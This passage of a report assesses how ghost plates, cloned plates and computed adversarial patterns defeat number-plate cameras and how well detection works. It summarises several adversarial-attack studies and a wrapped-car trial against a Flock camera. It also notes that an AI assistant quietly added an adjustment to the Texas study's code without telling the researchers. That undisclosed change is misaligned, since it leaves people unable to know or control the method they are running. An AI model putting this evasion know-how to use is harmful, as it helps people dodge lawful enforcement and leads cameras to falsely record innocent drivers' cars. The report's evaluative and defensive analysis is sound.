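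Other innocent causes need a different check. The same researchers found that the glue that holds a plate together or fixes it to the car can spoil the reflective layer, which may look like deliberate fading. Dirt can also look different in the two pictures. A weak infrared lamp makes every plate look dull, so the software should compare each plate with others the same camera photographed in the previous few minutes. If only one is dull, the cause is probably on that plate.

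At night the visible-light image may be too dark to read unless the camera has a white lamp or the street is well lit. This is a problem because cameras depend most on infrared at night, which is also when ghost plates are most useful to drivers.

### What the British trials counted

Greater Manchester Police officers make the same comparison by eye. They look at a plate normally and then through a handheld infrared viewer, and examine the plate if any characters fade or vanish. According to the College of Policing's *Identifying ghost license plates* (2025), the force began these checks in October 2024 after two constables saw the device in use in West Yorkshire. Manchester City Council paid £8,100 for 60 viewers, or £135 each.

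The viewer also shows which characters a camera would miss. Officers can then search camera records for the remaining characters, and may recover some of the vehicle's past movements from readings that nobody had linked to it. The device's main drawback is that it does not work properly in daylight.

By September 2025 the force had identified 230 vehicles, registered to addresses in 32 police areas. When a vehicle is registered outside its area, officers put a marker on the Police National Computer so that other forces can stop it. The marker helps officers who read the plate by eye, but a camera that cannot read it will not raise an alert.

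The College of Policing lists the practice as "Untested". Its account does not give the number of vehicles officers checked or the number they wrongly suspected, although a mistake is less likely to go unnoticed when the officer is standing next to the plate. The force says that ghost plates are almost always related to another, more serious offence. This may partly reflect where officers used the viewers, since the force trained the units that manage sex offenders and investigate serious collisions. The force also includes dodging fines in its examples of more serious offences.

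In Birmingham, West Midlands Police and the camera company Redspeed International ran a trial called Operation Phantom, which searched automatically using Redspeed's own ghost-plate cameras. The police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, announced 4,335 "non-compliant plates" in two weeks. Road Safety GB's *Operation Phantom exposes thousands of illegal ‘ghost plates’ in Birmingham* (2025) reports that these were detections of 2,961 separate vehicles. All the detections came from a single location, according to the Institute of Transport Administration's *MPs warn one-in-15 vehicles have illegal number plates* (2025).

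The announcements do not give the number of vehicles that passed. If 4,335 detections were one in 15 of all passages, only about 4,600 vehicles passed each day, which would be light traffic for a main city road. On a road carrying 20,000 a day, the share would be about one in 65. Without a traffic count, it is also impossible to judge the system's accuracy. At 20,000 vehicles a day, a system that wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary plates would produce about 4,200 detections in two weeks with no ghost plates on the road. Nothing suggests that the Birmingham cameras were that inaccurate, but the published totals cannot rule it out.

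The British manufacturer MAV Systems sells a rival camera that compares infrared and colour images. Mandel (2026), in *ANPR camera manufacturer wins ‘Innovation of the Year’*, reports that the camera identified 628 suspected users of disguised plates in 14 days at one parking site. This figure comes from a press release and counts suspected users, not confirmed ones. Mandel also writes that the camera "improved system performance by 20%" at the Port of Dover, but does not say whether that means more plates read, fewer errors or something else.

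| Check | Result | Vehicles checked | Who supplied the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham cameras, two weeks | 4,335 detections of 2,961 vehicles | Not stated | Police commissioner, using the maker's cameras |
| Greater Manchester viewers, about a year | 230 vehicles | Not stated | Greater Manchester Police |
| Parking site, 14 days | 628 suspected users | Not stated | MAV Systems, the maker |
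| London taxi checks | 41%, later 38% | About 1,000, later 800 | Transport for London |
| Joint operation in four places | 1 vehicle | Over 80 | City of Wolverhampton Council |

None of these accounts gives a false-alarm rate. Measuring one would require examining the actual plates on a random sample of flagged vehicles, or at least both pictures of each. Checking a sample of unflagged vehicles would show how many ghost plates the system misses. A maker that wants to sell cameras to the police could reasonably pay for both checks, with an independent body choosing the samples.

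The BBC returned to the subject with a Panorama documentary on 28 September 2026. Carwow's *What are ‘ghost’ and ‘cloned’ plates* (2026) reports that the programme's team found ghost plates on open sale for cash, with no questions asked. *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law* (Richman, 2026) reports that some DVLA-registered businesses also offered them without asking for proof of identity or of the vehicle's registration. The investigation is good evidence that the plates are easy to obtain, but it does not show how many drivers use them.

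Richman adds that police tests of the MAV camera have detected between a few hundred and a few thousand ghost plates a day in some busy areas. The Birmingham trial averaged about 310 a day, which is consistent with the lower end of that range. Some tests have run for nearly two years, which she takes as a sign that the system works, but a camera with a high false-alarm rate could run just as long if nobody examined the plates it flagged.

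Better figures may come from the National Roads Policing Coordination Centre, which the British government announced on 5 September 2026. The centre helps English forces share intelligence and data, and is testing goggles that detect ghost plates, according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*. It has also taken on a criminologist, Helen Wells, whose work includes evaluating the effect of new initiatives, according to Keele University's *Keele criminologist helping shape national response to illegal number plates*. The centre is well placed to ask every force for the same four figures: vehicles checked, vehicles flagged, plates examined and suspicions confirmed.

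### Cloned plates: checking the vehicle against its record

A cloned plate can come from a registered business and have a clean surface and lawful lettering. The Vehicle Identification Group's *Ghost Plates Panel Event* (2025), a letter to an MP from specialists based at Cranfield University, says the group had found over 135 registered suppliers who were prepared to make cloned plates. The letter does not give the number of suppliers the group approached, so the proportion willing to do this is unknown. The Observer's *DVLA urged to curb licence plate wild west* (2026) counted more than 45,000 approved outlets, up from about 34,000 six months earlier, and just six enforcement officers to supervise them.

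Recorded cloning cases in London rose 64% between 2021 and 2023, from 22,450 to 36,794. Regtransfers says the BBC obtained these figures from London councils through freedom-of-information requests, while the Institute of Transport Administration attributes the 64% figure to TfL. The figures count cases rather than cars, so one clone that drives through a charging zone every day can generate dozens. A council that installs more cameras will also record more cases, even if the number of clones stays the same. Many cases probably come to light only when the innocent owner disputes a fine.

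The most direct automatic check compares the vehicle in the picture with the official record. The plate reader reads the registration, and the system looks up the make, model and colour recorded for it. Separate software then estimates the same details from the picture. If the record describes a blue Ford hatchback and the picture shows a white van, the system flags the reading. According to Mandel, MAV's camera makes this comparison. However, the 628 suspects in the press release were users of disguised plates, so that number does not measure how well the camera finds clones.

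Misreads are the main source of false alarms in detecting cloned plates. When a camera gets one character wrong, it may return the registration of a different-looking vehicle, and the mismatch looks just like cloning. Suppose a system makes 100,000 readings and misreads 3% of them. If a third of those 3,000 misreads match the registration of a different-looking vehicle, they will produce 1,000 false flags, and fifty real clones would be hard to find among them. Rereading the plate in the stored picture, by eye or with different software, should come before any comparison of vehicles.

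Even when a camera reads a plate correctly, the vehicle in the picture may not match the official record for innocent reasons. Owners repaint cars, street lighting changes colours, infrared pictures don't show true colour, and the record can be out of date. In Britain a trailer carries the registration of the vehicle towing it, so a camera that photographs traffic from behind may report a caravan where the record lists a car. A system can treat these mismatches as weaker signals and wait for a second one at another camera.

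A more serious weakness is that a careful criminal copies the registration of a similar car. Carwow defines cloning as putting a duplicate registration on a vehicle of the same make and model. The comparison then shows no mismatch unless the colour differs. Details such as a roof rack, a dent or a sticker can distinguish two cars of the same model and colour, but only if someone has an earlier picture of the genuine one. Many police cameras may not have saved one, because British rules make the wider picture optional.

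### Searching for impossible journeys

Two cars with the same registration will sometimes be recorded in different places at or near the same time. A system can detect this without knowing what the cars look like. It divides the distance between the two cameras by the time between their readings, and flags the pair of readings if the resulting speed is implausibly high for a car.

Suppose one camera reads a registration at 14:00 and another, 120 km away, reads it at 14:30. A single car would have had to average 240 km/h. That is strong evidence of two cars, provided that both readings are right. At the 3% misread rate that the biometrics commissioner assumed for British cameras, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is:

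$$1 - 0.97^2 = 0.0591$$

or about 6%. An investigator therefore has to check both pictures before treating the pair as a clone.

Even 6% makes the search look more reliable than it is, because it applies to any two readings taken at random. The search almost never flags a car with a genuine plate that both cameras read correctly, so flagged pairs contain a much higher share of misreads. Suppose a region logs a million readings and 30,000 are misreads. If one misread in 500 happens to match the plate of a car that another camera has just read too far away for one car to have passed both, the search produces 60 false flags. If it also finds 20 real clones, three-quarters of its flags are false.

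Repeated impossible journeys do not prove that a plate has been cloned. A badly placed screw can make a reader record the same wrong registration for a car week after week. If that registration belongs to another car, the combined records will show impossible journeys, just as they would with a clone. Checking the pictures will distinguish the two cases at once, because in a misreading the plate on one car will not match the recorded text.

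Wrong clocks cause another kind of false alarm. A car that takes 30 minutes to drive 40 km averages 80 km/h. If the second camera's clock is 20 minutes slow, the log shows a 10-minute journey at 240 km/h. A wrong clock can be distinguished from a cloned plate because it produces impossible journeys for many registrations at the same camera, rather than for one registration at many pairs of cameras. A wrong location in a camera's settings has a similar effect, and a mobile camera that reports an old position can have it too.

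The search works best when the clone is far from the genuine car. With the limit set at 200 km/h, it flags two readings 100 km apart if they come within 30 minutes of each other, but readings 5 km apart only if they come within 90 seconds. A clone may go undetected for months if it operates in the same town as the genuine car or if its owner seldom drives. Lowering the limit would catch more clones, but it would also flag fast drivers and readings with small clock errors.

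Comparing where a plate has been read can also miss stolen plates. If a thief moves a genuine plate to another car, the original car no longer displays that registration, so there may be no second set of readings to conflict with the first. The vehicle check, which compares the car's appearance with the plate's record, can still work because the other car may not match that record, so the two methods complement each other.

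When two pictures clearly show the same registration on two cars, the pictures alone do not show which car is genuine. If the cars look different, the official record may identify the genuine one. If they look alike, someone has to inspect them, and until then an alert on that registration is as likely to get the innocent owner stopped as the person who copied the plate.

Rhead and colleagues, who worked with police plate readers, wrote that they had made progress on cloned plates and on countermeasures but would not publish those results. The secrecy makes sense, since a driver who knew the exact speed limit or vehicle details used in a search for cloned plates could plan around them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the error rates, so a buyer should ask to see trial results in confidence and to run the search on its own past readings.

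### A digital plate that could show another number

Plates with electronic displays make copying a registration even easier. *Hacking Digital License Plates* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces a report that Josep Rodriguez, a researcher at the security company IOActive, had found a way to make Reviver's digital plates show any characters or image. Reviver was the leading American seller of such plates and had sold 65,000 of them. According to Rodriguez, the weakness was in the plate's chips, so a software update could not fix it and Reviver would have to replace the chips in every display.

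The finding showed what the plates could do, but it is not evidence that drivers were doing it. Rodriguez needed physical access to the plate, so the person most likely to exploit the weakness is the vehicle's own driver. Someone able to show any image on the plate could also show a computed adversarial pattern, but a false number would be simpler.

Unlike an ordinary clone, a digital plate could change between two cameras and change back before an officer looked at it, so a roadside inspection might find the right number on the right car. The stored pictures would be better evidence, because they would show the same car, with the same dents and stickers, under two registrations on one stretch of road. A defender could also check each digital plate in the pictures against the list of vehicles that have one. If the registration belongs to a car with an ordinary metal plate, something is wrong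 even if the make, model and colour all match.

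## Computed patterns that make software misread a plate

A computed adversarial pattern can make software miss a licence plate or misread its characters, even when the plate is genuine and the camera's picture is clear enough for anyone to read. This differs from a ghost plate, which spoils the picture, and a cloned plate, which shows false characters. Researchers have often made adversarial patterns work on a computer and a few times on parked cars. In the broadest parked-car test, a 2026 Texas study, a printed pattern roughly halved one open-source reader's correct readings of one car.

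### Why a pattern has to work from many views

A driver can alter the plate but not the camera's picture of it, and does not control the distance, angle or light in which the picture is taken. A pattern computed for one exact picture usually stops working when any of these changes.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes in the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern that does well on average over many simulated views. For an attacker who wants any wrong answer, the general aim is:

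$$\max_{p \in A}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,J(\theta,\; t(x, p),\; y)\,\big]$$

*p* is the pattern, and *A* is the set of patterns the attacker allows, such as those that leave the characters uncovered. *x* is a picture of the vehicle, *t* is one set of viewing conditions, and *t(x, p)* is the picture a camera would take of the vehicle carrying the pattern under those conditions. *T* describes the range of conditions and how often each occurs, and 𝔼 is the average over that range. As before, *θ* is the model's weights, *y* the correct answer and *J* the loss. For impersonation, the attacker replaces *y* with the chosen false plate and minimizes the average loss.

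To illustrate the averaging with invented numbers, suppose the software misreads a plate whenever a pattern adds at least 3 to the loss, and the attacker considers five views. Pattern A adds 10 from straight ahead and nothing from the other four views, an average of 2. Pattern B adds 4 from every view, an average of 4. An attacker who compared the averages would choose B, which works in all five views, while one who checked only the straight-ahead view would choose A, which works only in that view.

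The average can also mislead. A pattern that added 25 in one view and nothing elsewhere would average 5 and score higher than B, although it fools the software in only one view. For the same reason, a tester should count misreads and missed plates, because a fall in the software's average confidence may change few of its results.

Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on solid objects. They 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern computed to make an image classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in 2. It labelled a baseball designed to pass as an espresso as espresso in 59 of 100 photographs, and correctly in 10. It had correctly labelled unaltered copies of both objects every time.

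They also found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work in a wider range of conditions. This helps defenders, because a pattern that worked on every road and at every hour would probably look odd in a stored picture. The attacker also has to guess *T*, and the calculation doesn't ensure that the pattern will work in conditions the simulation left out.

Printing is one of those conditions, since printers shift colours and blur fine detail. *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much printing weakens a pattern, using 20 pictures of cars and a plate detector the researchers had trained themselves. A pattern computed to survive changes of angle, light and blur hid the plate in 19 of the 20 pictures on the computer. When the researchers printed those 19 and photographed the prints with a phone, the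 plate stayed hidden in 11. The number rose to 14 when they added a simulated printer to the calculation.

A difference of three pictures could easily be chance. The second calculation also allowed each pixel to change three times as much as the first did, so the simulated printer may not explain all of the difference. The prints lay flat on a table under indoor lighting, which is a much easier test than a plate on a car. The drop from 19 to 11 is the more useful result, because it shows how far a success rate measured on a computer can overstate how well a printed pattern will work.

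### Hiding the plate or changing its characters

An attack on the detector tries to push its confidence that a plate is present below the threshold, so that the character reader never receives a picture. This is difficult because a detector proposes many overlapping rectangles for each picture, and the system can still read the plate unless the attacker suppresses all the strong ones. *Beyond Digital Domain* (Yang, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a detector that proposed 1,917 rectangles per picture.

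An attack on the character reader changes the text the software reads without interfering with the detector. One wrong character is enough for disruption. Only this kind of attack can achieve impersonation, because hiding a plate cannot put another number in the log.

The pattern's position also matters because the character reader receives only what lies inside the detector's rectangle. If the rectangle fits the plate tightly, a pattern printed around the plate has no effect on the text. To change the characters from outside the plate, the attacker must first make the detector draw a larger rectangle. This conflicts with hiding the plate, which requires the detector to draw no rectangle. The Texas researchers tried to do both with one pattern, which probably explains their oddest result.

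### Four forms of attack

The simplest attack changes only the digital picture of a plate. Gu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on License Plate Recognition Systems*, altered the pixels of plate pictures before passing them to HyperLPR, an open-source Chinese reader. They report that they could make it fail on any of their 1,150 pictures. On the road, this would require access to the pictures before the software reads them, and someone with that access could substitute another picture instead.

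Several of the published readings have eight characters, although the Chinese plates in the study have seven, so a defender could reject them with a simple format check. Confidence scores would have been less useful. HyperLPR read one genuine plate correctly with a confidence of 0.991. It read an altered picture of the same plate as a false number that the researchers had chosen, and its confidence was 0.998. An operator who sent only low-confidence readings for human review would have accepted the false one.

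In the second form, the computed marks look like ordinary dirt. Qian and colleagues' *Spot evasion attacks* (2020) searched for the positions on a plate where mud-like spots would most disrupt recognition. In a comparison of earlier plate attacks, Kalidasu and Ganapathy, who conducted the Texas study, list a 93.3% success rate for this one at producing a chosen wrong answer. All of those tests took place on a computer, and real mud would be hard to place accurately. Spots may still be the hardest form to investigate. Dirt already makes plates difficult to read in moving traffic, and drivers often tamper with plates deliberately, as *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks* (2023) points out, so a picture of a spotted plate will rarely show whether the cause was dirt or tampering.

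The third form uses light and was tried physically in 2019. In *RoLMA*, Zha, Meng and colleagues computed where spots of light should fall on a plate to make HyperLPR misread it. They started with 2,000 plate pictures, half real and half synthetic. Computed spots produced some wrong reading in 97.3% of attempts and a chosen wrong reading in 89.15%. Random spots caused misreadings in only 1.9% of the same pictures, which shows that the calculation caused the failures and that stray light would seldom do the same.

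They then lit the plate of one parked car and filmed two short videos of it from two to three metres away. After they discarded blurred frames, 922 of the 1,600 remained, and HyperLPR misread 843 (91.4%). Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so this amounts to far fewer than 922 separate tests. The test also used a stationary car and excluded more than 40% of the frames for blur, though those frames may be closer to what a camera records in traffic. Kalidasu and Ganapathy list the 91.4% as an impersonation rate, but Zha and colleagues counted every misread, whether or not it matched the plate they had chosen.

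Witnesses would probably not have noticed anything wrong. Zha and colleagues showed 20 altered pictures to 101 people, who read the plates correctly about 94% of the time. Most of those who noticed the spots took them for the car's own plate light or some other normal light. The respondents saw computed pictures and had a median age of 22, so the result is weak evidence of what trained traffic officers would notice.

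The fourth form is a printed surround, which leaves the plate untouched. Kalidasu and Ganapathy report that Zhang, Qin and Pan's *LPLA* (2024) used one against a detector and succeeded in 95.6% of digital tests, but that its physical test consisted of a single picture taken in ideal conditions.

Yang and colleagues made metal plates with a computed pattern in the background and mounted them on parked cars. From one to five metres away, their own detector found an ordinary plate in 97% of video frames and the most effective patterned plate in 27%. Detection was 42% when the pattern was kept away from the characters and 80% when it was confined to one end of the plate. A person checking the pictures would be more likely to notice the larger patterns.

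All three plates worked better indoors than outdoors. Indoors, the detector found the most effective one in only 11% of frames. Kalidasu and Ganapathy leave this study out of their comparison, although it provides stronger physical evidence than most of the studies they include.

| Form | Study | Part attacked | Test on a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered picture file | Gu and colleagues | Character reader | None |
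| Mud-like spots | Qian and colleagues | Character reader | None |
| Projected light | Zha and colleagues | Character reader | One parked car, two videos |
| Patterned metal plate | Yang and colleagues | Detector | Parked cars, outdoors |
| Printed surround | Zhang, Qin and Pan | Detector | One picture |
| Printed surround | Kalidasu and Ganapathy | Both | One parked car, four kinds of lighting |

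The success rates in these studies should not be ranked against each other. Some researchers counted pictures and others counted video frames, and some threw out the frames that were hardest to read. They also attacked different software, most of it now several years old.

### The Texas study: one car, one reader and AI-written code

Kalidasu and Ganapathy asked whether someone with little money or technical knowledge could carry out such an attack. They named their printed surround SPAR (Street-legal Physical Adversarial Rim) because they argue it is legal in Texas. It sits behind the plate and covers none of it. They computed it for one car with one plate, using 300 of their own photographs of that car and the full weights of fast-alpr, a current open-source reader.

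One version, the disruption pattern, was meant to cause a failure of any kind, and the other, the impersonation pattern, was meant to make the software return one particular false plate. That false plate differed from the real one by only two characters, so making the software return an unrelated number would presumably be harder.

The attack cost less than $100, excluding testing, and about half of that was for printing. Two AI assistants, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote all the code from the researchers' general descriptions and suggested the study's two main technical ideas. Both ideas were already well known in image processing, and Yang and colleagues had used one of them, a way of keeping the pattern smooth, to compute their metal plates. One assistant added a small mathematical adjustment without telling the researchers, so they did not fully control the method they were testing.

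This is good evidence that programming skill is no longer much of a barrier. It is weaker evidence about complete beginners, because the researchers knew what to ask for and could judge the results, and the study had no comparison group working without AI. Newer assistants have since replaced both models, so the barrier is probably lower now. The researchers withheld their software because they feared that others could use AI to adapt it to commercial systems.

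They photographed the parked car with a phone from about 1.5 to 15 metres away and up to six metres to either side. The lighting was full sun, dusk, dim street light or darkness with a camera flash. They also took pictures from a drone in full sun, at heights of up to 3.5 metres. They repeated the test without a surround for comparison.

| Measure | Disruption pattern | Impersonation pattern |
|---|---|---|
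| Fall in correct readings, all photographs | 49.2% | 39.8% |
| Best result | 60.0% fall in correct readings, in full sun | Chosen false plate in 17.8% of images, at dusk |
| Chosen false plate returned, all photographs | Not applicable | 13.8% |
| Fall in the detector's average confidence | 17.8% | 3.2% |

The falls in correct readings are relative to the same reader's performance without a surround. If it normally read 90 of 100 photographs correctly, a fall of 49.2% would leave about 46. That is poor protection for a driver hoping to go unrecorded. If each camera had an independent 46% chance of reading the plate, a car that passed three of them would have about an 84% chance of being read correctly at least once. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a pattern that works in bright sun will tend to work at every camera on a sunny afternoon.

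The impersonation figure should worry the owners of other cars more. Being misread as a chosen plate in one image out of seven is not a reliable disguise, but a single misread can falsely record an innocent person's car on a road. The same journey would probably also produce correct readings and other misreads, so comparing readings from neighbouring cameras could expose the false record.

Changes in viewing angle had little effect on either pattern. To find out why, the researchers recomputed the patterns without simulating perspective and compared both versions on a computer. Without the simulation, correct readings of the disruption pattern more than doubled, and successful impersonations fell by 70%. This supports the reasoning behind averaging over many views.

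On a computer, the full disruption pattern removed 72.5% of correct readings. If the weaker version allowed 107% more correct readings than the full pattern, it still removed about 43% of them. Even a badly computed surround therefore prevented many correct readings, and perhaps any busy border would prevent some. The study cannot separate the effect of the calculation from the effect of clutter around the plate, because the researchers compared their patterns with no surround and never with an ordinary decorative one. Zha and colleagues did make that kind of comparison when they tried random spots of light.

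### Why the pattern helped the reader at night

In darkness with a flash, the disruption pattern improved plate recognition instead of hindering it. Compared with no surround, correct readings rose by 35%, missed plates fell by 44% and misreads fell by 22%.

In Kalidasu and Ganapathy's explanation, the reflective plate's characters stand out sharply in the flash and are easy to read once the detector has found the plate. Without a surround, the detector often failed to find it. The researchers had computed the pattern partly to make the detector draw its rectangle around the whole surround, so that the printed shapes would reach the character reader. At night the detector apparently still responded to the surround and drew a rectangle that contained the bright plate, but the printed shapes beside the plate were too dim to interfere.

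The explanation fits the numbers, but the researchers did not test it separately. The impersonation pattern showed the effect much less, and it also influenced the detector's confidence much less.

The result matters for police cameras because most of them use a flash, usually infrared, and rely on the same reflection. It does not show that they are safe, however, because all the Texas photographs used visible light. Printed colours that contrast strongly to the eye may or may not contrast in infrared. Only a test with an infrared camera would show which, and the researchers list such cameras among the subjects for future work.

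### What the Texas results leave open

A pattern computed for one plate may fail on another, because the software's output also depends on the plate's characters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy do not claim that their patterns would work on a second plate or vehicle. They also tested the disruption pattern on a larger version of the detector they had attacked, and it lowered confidence by 14%, compared with 21% for the attacked version. Because the two versions are closely related, this is only mild evidence that the pattern would work on other detectors.

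The car was stationary during the test. Passing traffic adds motion blur, and a roadside camera may take several pictures of each vehicle, any of which could give a correct reading. But a fixed camera photographs each lane from nearly the same angle, so an attacker who knew the site could prepare for a much narrower range of views than the researchers did.

Full access to the weights is the assumption that most favours the attacker. Anyone can download an open-source reader, but the makers of commercial systems normally keep their weights private. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not try their pattern on commercial systems, to avoid helping real attackers. Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested computed patterns against commercial products in *CIAplates* (2026).

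## Whether computed patterns work on commercial cameras

Computed patterns can defeat commercial recognition products, but laboratory success is a poor predictor of whether they will. In the broadest test on commercial products, which used traffic-sign readers in cars, 28 of 30 attempts to apply a published attack failed. The evidence on police plate readers is much thinner, consisting mainly of one academic study of plate-reading software and a test of a wrapped Toyota, which a Flock camera kept detecting until the testers covered the car's windows.

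### Why a pattern may not carry over

An attacker without a commercial camera's weights usually has to compute a pattern against a free model and rely on it transferring to the camera. Transfer can work because networks that learned the same task from similar pictures tend to respond to similar features. It works best when the two models are closely related, so secrecy may protect a commercial model less if the company built it from a popular free detector. Patterns computed against older kinds of network often fail against transformers, a newer design.

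A camera system may also contain several models. If they run in sequence, as in a plate reader that must find a plate before reading it, the attacker only has to fool one of them, but if two detectors look for the same car independently, the attacker has to fool both. If a pattern hid the car from each detector 40% of the time and their failures were unrelated, it would hide the car from both only 16% of the time.

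Before any model runs, the camera may adjust, compress and shrink the picture in ways that outsiders seldom know. Suppose it halves the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If a pattern makes two pixels in each block 20 levels brighter and the other two 20 levels darker, the average stays the same and the pattern disappears. A printed design can also disappear under infrared light if its inks reflect infrared equally.

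Repeated pictures matter too, and their effect depends on what the attacker wants. If *q* is the chance that a pattern works in one picture, and the camera takes *n* independent pictures, then:

$$P(\text{works in every picture}) = q^n \qquad P(\text{works in at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

A driver who wants to go unrecorded needs the pattern to work every time. A pattern that hides the plate in 90% of pictures would hide it in all of ten pictures only about 35% of the time. An attacker who wants to plant a false reading may need just one success, and a pattern that works in only 10% of pictures would succeed at least once in ten pictures about 65% of the time. Pictures of the same car resemble one another, so the real figure would be higher than 35% in the first case and lower than 65% in the second. Software that compares all the readings of a car and keeps the most common one would remove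 much of the attacker's advantage.

### What happened when researchers tested real cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its computed signs consistently fooled a car's sign reader in real driving, although the researchers had no knowledge of the reader's model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States to see whether such results were typical.

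They chose three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, and computed each one against two free detectors. They put the resulting stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, then drove the cars towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They ran each combination three times.

The average transfer success was 51.6% in the original papers but 6.67% against the cars. Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both against one car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 never worked. The published rates also did not show which attack was the most dangerous. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from an attack with a published rate of 18.9%.

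Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs is one major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. When the researchers recalculated earlier results on that basis, some attacks reported to succeed about 50% to 90% of the time had success rates of 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

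| Function tested | Remembers a detected sign | Attack combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only function without it resisted all six attacks and the only function that failed had it. Differences between the cars' secret models and the free ones probably mattered at least as much.

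The 6.67% figure should not be applied directly to plate readers, which differ from the tested systems in their models, lighting and number of pictures. It is also not an upper limit, because the researchers reused existing attacks without tuning them to each car. The figure is an average, and the one vulnerable system failed every time against two of the six attacks. An operator has to test a particular camera to find out whether it is vulnerable.

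### Computed patterns on digital plates

Asavisanu and colleagues at the University of Southern California offer the most direct evidence on plate-reading products. They displayed computed patterns on digital licence plates with electrophoretic screens, the technology used in e-readers. The patterns succeeded against two plate-reading programs, OpenALPR and Plate Recognizer, and against Qwen3-VL, a general AI model that can answer questions about pictures, such as which characters are on a plate.

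The patterns covered less than 6.2% of the plate. On a standard American plate of 12 by 6 inches, that is under 4.5 square inches, about the area of one character. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's printed surround needed far more room, and they tested it only on an open-source reader.

The researchers compared several ways of computing the patterns and tested them on physical hardware, in a test bed and in real-world conditions, so the study is stronger evidence than a test on image files. Its main finding is that each product can be fooled, which is a weaker claim than a success rate at a given distance or speed. A complete police camera adds its own lamp, lens and processing, any of which could make the pattern less effective.

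A screen gives the attacker an advantage over print because it can change the pattern as conditions change, or remove it altogether, while a printed pattern has to work in every condition the car will meet. The genuine number can also stay visible, so an officer driving behind may see nothing false.

Asavisanu and colleagues also found that countermeasures to their attack are practical. The maker of a digital plate could restrict what its screen can show, although the chip weakness that Josep Rodriguez found in Reviver's plates might let an owner get round a software restriction. An operator could also compare pictures of the same digital plate from neighbouring cameras, because marks that disappear between one camera and the next a minute later are unlikely to be dirt.

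### The wrapped Toyota

Bill Swearingen, a security professional and founder of SIXCYBER, runs noRecognition, a project that uses AI to generate adversarial patterns. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, he and the automotive YouTube channel Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns past a Flock camera. He said afterwards, "We proved it was effective," according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

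In *An "invisible" car?*, Cluley (2026) describes a test in which the camera recorded a car wrapped in a pattern, but its detection software logged nothing. The wrap left the licence plate uncovered. If the account is right, the pattern did not have to make the plate unreadable, because the software never registered a vehicle. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* was more cautious, noting that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released the video.

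In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* gave a fuller and less impressive account. The camera's software classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows.

Swearingen says the camera does not save a photograph when its confidence is below 75%. If so, the pattern needed to lower the score by little more than 15 percentage points, which is much easier than making the car undetectable. But Flock could use a different threshold at other sites or change it in an update.

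The August and September accounts may describe the same trial, so they should not be counted as two independent successes. Donut Media had promised to release video of the August test within weeks, and the September account describes a Donut Media video with the same model of car. If so, the August reports left out the most important detail, that wrapping the body had not been enough.

The trial's biggest weakness is that it did not test a plain wrap for comparison. Windows help make a car recognisable, so covering them with anything might have lowered the camera's confidence. Driving the same Yaris past the camera with its body and windows covered in a single colour would have shown how much the computed pattern added. The accounts also omit the number of passes, the car's speed, its distance from the camera and the lighting, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

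The trial may not have tested transfer either. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that Swearingen had examined a detector file from Flock's cameras. If he used that file to develop the wrap, the result shows what an attacker can do with the camera's own model, but gives little evidence about patterns computed only against free models.

The wrap is an impractical way to avoid cameras because it blocks the driver's view through the windows and makes the car extremely easy for people to recognise. Swearingen said the wheels also caused trouble, and Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras take account of wheels and heat as well as a car's general shape. For a defender, the trial's most useful lesson is that a camera may have captured a car even if the log has no entry for it. If the camera keeps video, a person reviewing it would find this car at once, but a search of the vehicle records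 would miss it.

### What defeating 11 models means

Swearingen claims to have defeated 11 open-source models, which TechSpot says include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon and Clearview AI, a face-recognition service. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) goes further, concluding from his claim that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, Axon's police body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. But defeating one component doesn't show that the patterns would defeat the finished product.

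According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), the project's list contains five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. None of the 11 reads licence plates. One person detector came from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras, which makes it more relevant than the others, but the claim is still not evidence about software that reads characters.

No single pattern defeated all 11 either. In *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), Swearingen said that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me" and that he was still looking for one pattern that works across many. A wearer would need such a pattern because a person walking through a city passes cameras from several makers.

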